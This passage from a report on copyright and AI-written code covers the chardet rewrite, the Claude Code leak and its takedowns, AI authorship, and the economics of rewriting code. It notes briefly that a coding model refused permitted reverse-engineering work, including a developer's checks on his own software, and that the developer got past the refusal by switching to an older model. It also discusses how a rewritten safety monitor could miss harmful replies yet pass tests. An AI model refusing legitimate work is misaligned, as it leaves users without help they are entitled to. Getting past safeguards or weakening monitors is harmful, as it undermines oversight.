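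US law also has certification marks, which show buyers that a product meets a standard set by someone other than its maker. The owner must monitor how others use the mark, cannot refuse it to a product that meets the standard, and cannot put it on its own products. OpenAI could not put its own certification mark on GPT-6, but an independent testing institute could certify models from every lab.

For AgentHarm, such an institute could require developers to run the unaltered tasks, submit the model for testing on the private ones, and disclose any training on the public ones. A company that falsely displayed the mark would risk a trademark suit, in which the institute would not have to prove that training on the tasks infringed copyright. The mark would give buyers and regulators a reason to ask why a model had no certificate, but it would not stop a criminal from using the tasks, or a company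 from training on them and never applying for certification.

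## AI rewrites of licensed and leaked code

Copyright stops people from copying a program's code, but anyone may write new code that does the same job. Writing new code used to be expensive, so most companies found it cheaper to obey a license or pay for one. By March 2026 an AI coding agent could rewrite some programs in days. Two disputes began that month, one over a small open-source library and the other over the leaked code of a commercial product.

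### The chardet rewrite

The Python library chardet detects which character encoding a text uses so that other programs can read the text correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by translating code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has published every release since 2012. The license kept chardet out of Python's standard library. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard saying in 2021 that he would change the license if he could.

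At the start of March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0, written by Claude, under the MIT license. The detailed plan for the rewrite is dated February 25, so the work took about five days. Blanchard kept the package's name and the functions that other programs call, so users could switch without changing anything. According to a reader's comment under Corbet's article, the release notes reported a thirtyfold gain in speed and a rise in accuracy from 88.2% to 98.1% on the project's own tests.

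Pilgrim reappeared within days to object. He argued that the LGPL requires modified versions to keep the license. He said the maintainers' claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, in which the people writing the new program have never seen the original. He added that using an AI model gave them no extra rights.

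Blanchard agreed that his rewrite was not a clean room, since he had worked on the old code for over a decade. But he said that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show by measurement that his did not. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He then used JPlag, a plagiarism detector, to compare releases. JPlag reduces each program to a sequence of basic elements, such as loops and assignments, and looks for matching runs, so it can find copied code even if the variables have been renamed. Willison (2026) reports the results in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*.

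| Releases compared | Similarity | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 and the release before it | At most 1.29% | Reuse of the code that Blanchard was maintaining |
| 7.0 and 1.1, from 2012 | 0.64% | Reuse of code closer to Pilgrim's original |
| Older releases with one another | Mostly 80–93% | How alike releases look when programmers edit existing files |

These figures are good evidence that version 7.0 is not an edited copy of the old files, but weaker evidence that Claude did not follow the old design. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, though most people would say it derived from the original. A more useful comparison would be with an AI rewrite deliberately based on the old source code. If that also scored about 1%, Blanchard's result would be little evidence that Claude worked independently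 of the old code.

Willison noticed that, according to the plan, Claude opened one file from the old project, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude had also very probably been trained on chardet, although outsiders cannot confirm this. Willison leaned toward thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found the arguments on both sides credible.

### How courts compare programs

The best-known American test for comparing programs comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1992. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai wrote an Altai program in which about 30% of the code was copied from his old employer. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the copied code away and had eight other programmers replace it, which took about six months. Altai paid damages for the first version but won on the rewritten one.

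Under the *Altai* test, a court divides the original program into layers, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. It then filters out the unprotected parts of each layer, including material in the public domain, and compares the rest with the other program. For many system prompts, this filtering would leave little to compare.

The second step would remove much of chardet. Nobody owns the idea of guessing an encoding from patterns of bytes, and international standards determine many of those patterns. The list that Claude opened consists mostly of facts. The function names that Blanchard kept were probably safe to copy too, because the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java's programming interface was fair use. That leaves how Pilgrim and later contributors organized and wrote the program where they had a real choice,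 and Mozilla made some of those choices.

JPlag does no such filtering. Two programs could match closely without infringement because they follow the same standard. A rewrite could also score low and still reproduce an original structure. A court would probably hear experts on both points.

Richard Fontana, who helped write the GPLv3 and LGPLv3, said later in March that he saw no basis so far for requiring version 7.0 to stay under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified protected expression that survived from the earlier versions, or offered another workable theory of how version 7.0 violated the license. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this is probably right under copyright law. A closer comparison of the two programs could still reveal surviving expression, but the burden of finding it is on Pilgrim.

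### What a clean room proves

A clean room is meant to produce evidence that new code was not copied. A copyright owner has to prove copying, but witnesses are rare, so courts usually infer it from access to the original and similarities between the works. In 1982 Compaq had one team study the IBM PC's built-in startup software and write a specification, from which a second team wrote new code. The second team had never seen IBM's code, so Compaq could attribute any similarity to the specification or to chance.

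American law does not require this separation. In 1989 a federal judge in California ruled for the chipmaker NEC against Intel, although the programmer who wrote NEC's microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, had studied Intel's. NEC had later hired an outside engineer to write a clean-room version, which resembled Intel's code in many of the same places. This helped NEC's defense because it suggested that the hardware had dictated the similarities.

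Pilgrim's objection about exposure is therefore relevant but not decisive. Exposure establishes access, and a person can infringe by unconsciously reproducing something they remember, as can a model. In a discussion of AI rewrites among Linux developers, Theodore Tso (2026) noted that researchers had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He questioned whether a model trained on a program can cleanly write its replacement from another model's specification.

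Meeker is less worried and suggests that an AI model could be a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who produces the new program. Tso's doubt is a strong objection to calling this process a clean room, but it matters less to the outcome if the original is public. Anyone can then search the new code for memorized passages, which JPlag is fairly good at finding, whereas only the owner of a secret original can check.

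In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected another argument that American developers might have used against AI-written code. A group of GitHub contributors had sued OpenAI and Microsoft under a law against removing copyright notices, alleging that the companies' models produced code similar to the contributors' own without the notices (Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). According to the law firm Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court held that the coding assistant Copilot creates new code, not copies with the notices stripped out. The ruling does not settle when new code is similar enough to infringe copyright, so it would not stop Pilgrim from bringing an ordinary copyright claim.

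Pilgrim does not seem to have sued. Corbet predicted that the new license would stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. Blanchard has since replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, a permissive license that does not even require users to keep a notice. By April the project described its new releases as "not derivative of the original chardet code", according to a copy of its description on the software-analysis site Meterian. The project also said that Blanchard had put Pilgrim's lost changes back into its public history, which will make comparison easier if anyone sues.

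### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic mistakenly packaged a release of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a 59.8-megabyte file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou quickly found the file, which gave access to nearly 2,000 source files and about 512,000 lines of code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error and said that no sensitive customer data was exposed.

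The leak exposed the scaffold, the code that assembles what the model reads and carries out its actions, but not the weights of any Claude model. Companies often keep such code secret, and American trade secret law can restrain people who know they received a secret by accident. That protection is hard to keep once thousands of strangers have the secret, so Anthropic turned to copyright.

Under the DMCA, a website is not liable for infringing material that its users post if it meets certain conditions, including removing the material promptly after a proper notice. In the notice, the copyright owner must identify the work and the copies, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. No judge reviews the notice, and the owner does not need to know who posted the copy or to have registered the copyright. Before suing, however, the owner of an American work generally has to apply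 for registration and wait for a decision. Entr'Ouvert took 13 years to win damages from Orange, while Anthropic had copies of its code removed within about a day.

Websites have little reason to examine takedown claims, so takedowns are fast and mistakes are likely. GitHub users can make linked copies of projects, called forks. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* says that forks stay online unless the notice identifies them, since they may differ from the original project. But the network around the leaked code had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). An earlier Anthropic notice, in March 2025, affected a network of 15, according to GitHub (2025).

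Anthropic soon withdrew most of the request, leaving one repository and 96 forks, or about 1.2% of what GitHub had disabled. Many of the others were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). That title overstates the number of notices. GitHub said it processed them against a network of 8,100 repositories, according to *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a PCMag article reposted by APH Networks. A single notice can cover many repositories. The 2,661 notices GitHub received in 2025 affected 47,288 repositories, an average of almost 18 each.

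The Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement in 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). If websites have less to fear from copyright owners as a result, some may respond more slowly to takedown notices.

### The rewrite that stayed online

Takedown notices do not remove copies from people's own computers, and websites outside the United States may ignore them. The notices also work poorly against rewrites. On the night of the takedowns, a Korean developer named Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite Claude Code's core architecture in Python. Jenkins reports that the result, Claw-Code, collected about 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. It was still online at the end of April.

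Anthropic could have sent GitHub a notice claiming that Claw-Code was a derivative work. If Jin had objected, Anthropic would have had to sue or see the project restored. A suit over literal copies would be fairly simple, but a suit over a Python rewrite would require the *Altai* comparison, and Anthropic would have to show which original parts of the code's structure remained in the rewrite.

Jin's position still looks weaker than Blanchard's, because a translation is a derivative work and Jin's project began as a response to the leaked code itself. Claw-Code's developers say that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic source code in it. Such a finding would rule out literal copying but not copied structure, and Jenkins notes that no court has tested the claim against Claude Code. She also doubts that fair use would clearly cover the project, because it could compete with Anthropic's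 subscriptions. Most cases that allowed copying during reverse engineering concerned products that had to work with an existing system, whereas Claw-Code might replace one.

### Who can license AI-written code

Anthropic would also have to show that it owns a copyright in what Jin took. About 90% of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear the case. But Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, and Anthropic's engineers presumably did much more than run Claude Code.

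Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) describes a case that could come closer to answering the question. Jason Allen made an image with Midjourney, revised it in Photoshop and tried to register the whole picture. In a January brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) argued that the machine-made image is not copyrightable and remained part of the picture after Allen's modest changes. The case was still pending in Colorado in May, and no ruling seems to have followed.

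The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not make someone the author of AI output. People can still hold copyright in what they wrote themselves, their creative edits, and their original selection or arrangement of the pieces. If an engineer writes a function and asks Claude to improve it, the engineer may keep a copyright in whatever is still recognizable from the original. The 90% figure therefore does not show how much of Claude Code is unprotected, because it does not measure how closely people directed and edited the work.

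Even if copyright covered only 10% of the code, that would be about 51,000 lines, more than enough to support a claim against someone who copied all of it. The claim would be weaker against someone who copied only selected parts. Suppose a lab publishes a 10,000-line safety scaffold under the GPL, and an AI model wrote 9,000 of the lines with little human direction. A company that ships the whole package has copied the lab's 1,000 lines and must follow the license. If the company takes only an AI-written check for leaked personal data, the lab may have no copyright to enforce. Programmers often record an AI model's contributions in a project's history, which would help the company find the unprotected parts.

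Lack of copyright ownership matters much less for a permissive license, which imposes few conditions. Blanchard wrote none of the new chardet by hand, though he says he designed and reviewed every part. When he moved it to 0BSD, he dropped the notice requirement, the only condition that owning the code would have let him enforce. Meeker points out that who owns the new code is also a separate issue from whether it infringes the old. A program can have no copyright owner and still contain somebody else's protected work.

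Companies have begun to document their engineers' contributions, keep people involved in high-value projects and rely more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. But trade secrets can leak by accident, as Anthropic's packaging mistake showed.

### How cheap rewriting has become

Altai's eight programmers spent about six months replacing part of one program. Much larger jobs took less time in 2026. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, slightly more than Claude Code, and one engineer supervising Claude ported it in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports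 that the AI used for that project cost about $120,000. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Other people have rewritten programs without seeing the source code. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released open-source imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released barely two weeks earlier. Thomas describes them as clean-room versions based on public specifications and observing Adobe's software. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, cautions that nobody yet knows whether that description would stand up to scrutiny, or how much of the code Claude wrote.

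| Rewrite | Time | Who owned the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| chardet 7.0 | About 5 days | Pilgrim, Blanchard and other contributors | Working replacement |
| Claw-Code | First version overnight | Anthropic | Core architecture only at first |
| Bun | 11 days | The project itself | Complete port |
| GitHub's Copilot agent software | About 3.5 months | GitHub | Complete rebuild |
| Thomas's Adobe imitations | Unclear, perhaps about two weeks | Adobe | Early test versions |

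The two largest complete rewrites are imperfect evidence about rewriting code to avoid a license, because the developers were replacing their own software. They had the source code, knew why it worked as it did and could compare the versions freely. A company that wanted to avoid a copyleft license could also read the source code, but doing so would strengthen the owner's evidence that the company had access to it. A company imitating closed software has even less to work from, and Thomas called his own programs "super early alpha".

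Still, $120,000 is less than a quarter of what Orange had to pay Entr'Ouvert for lost earnings, and most safety scaffolds are probably far smaller than GitHub's program. If a lab puts a few thousand lines of monitoring code under the GPL, a company unwilling to publish its changes could probably have the monitor rewritten for very little money.

Some companies are trying to make such services harder to use. According to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening*, users reported at the end of October that Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had begun refusing reverse-engineering work, including a developer's checks on his own software. He avoided the refusals by switching to an older model. Walled Culture expects such limits to push people toward open-weight models.

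### What still deters a rewrite

Meeker thinks a clean-room rewrite is rarely worthwhile if its only purpose is to avoid copyleft, because maintaining a separate version of the program nearly always costs more than obeying the license. Every time the original developers fix a security flaw, the company has to check whether its rewrite has the same one. AI agents make maintenance cheaper as well as rewriting, so her argument is probably weaker than it was for human programmers. It remains fairly strong for safety code, which developers have to keep updating as users find new ways around it.

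Users also need a reason to trust a rewrite. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that chardet's value was in its name, which thousands of projects already listed as a dependency, and that independently written code should have had a different name. Meeker is more sympathetic to Blanchard, since the name may now stand for his years of work. A stranger who rewrote chardet would not have had that advantage. Neither would a company that replaced a well-known safety monitor with its own version, because test results for the original would not apply to the replacement.

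A safety monitor is harder to test than a library like chardet. Blanchard's plan began with the tests, which let Claude check its work against known answers. A monitor has to catch rare events, and a public test suite may include few of them. Suppose a rewritten monitor misses one in a thousand harmful replies that the original would have caught. It would still have about a 74% chance of passing 300 representative tests. Across 100,000 harmful replies, it would miss about 100 that the original would have caught.

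As an apparently satirical warning about AI rewrites, a service called MALUS offered to have one AI model describe an open-source program and another write a replacement. A commentary on Mondaq notes that no court has tested the idea. That doubt may not deter a hobbyist with no money, but a large company has to consider an injunction against a product it has already shipped. The commentary suggests considering patents and advises open-source publishers to release less documentation. A lab that released less documentation would also make its safety code harder for honest users to install correctly.

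Some programmers have responded to AI rewriting by choosing stricter licenses. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, announced in November 2026 that it would move from the MIT license to the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), its developers said people had copied unfinished code without credit or used AI models to disguise its origin. The GPL gives the developers a claim against a company that sells a closed product containing their code, but no more power than Pilgrim has over a rewrite that contains none of it. The change also creates a problem for honest users, since the OpenBSD operating system, whose supporters had valued the permissive terms, relies on Asahi's startup software.

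### Rewriting as a way to spread a technique

The ease of rewriting code with AI can also help a lab that wants other companies to adopt its safeguards. A company whose lawyers forbid AGPL code can have an AI agent write a monitor from the lab's published description. A small developer working in another programming language can do the same without hiring a specialist. The technique can then reach products that the original license would have excluded, much as Blanchard hoped a new license would let chardet into Python's standard library.

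A lab could encourage good rewrites by publishing a clear specification and many tests, while keeping other tests private to check whether a rewrite works on unfamiliar cases. But the lab would have no right to see the rewritten code and might never learn that it existed. If the lab later discovered that its method missed a certain kind of personal data, it could correct its own package within a day, but it would have no list of companies running rewrites with the same flaw.
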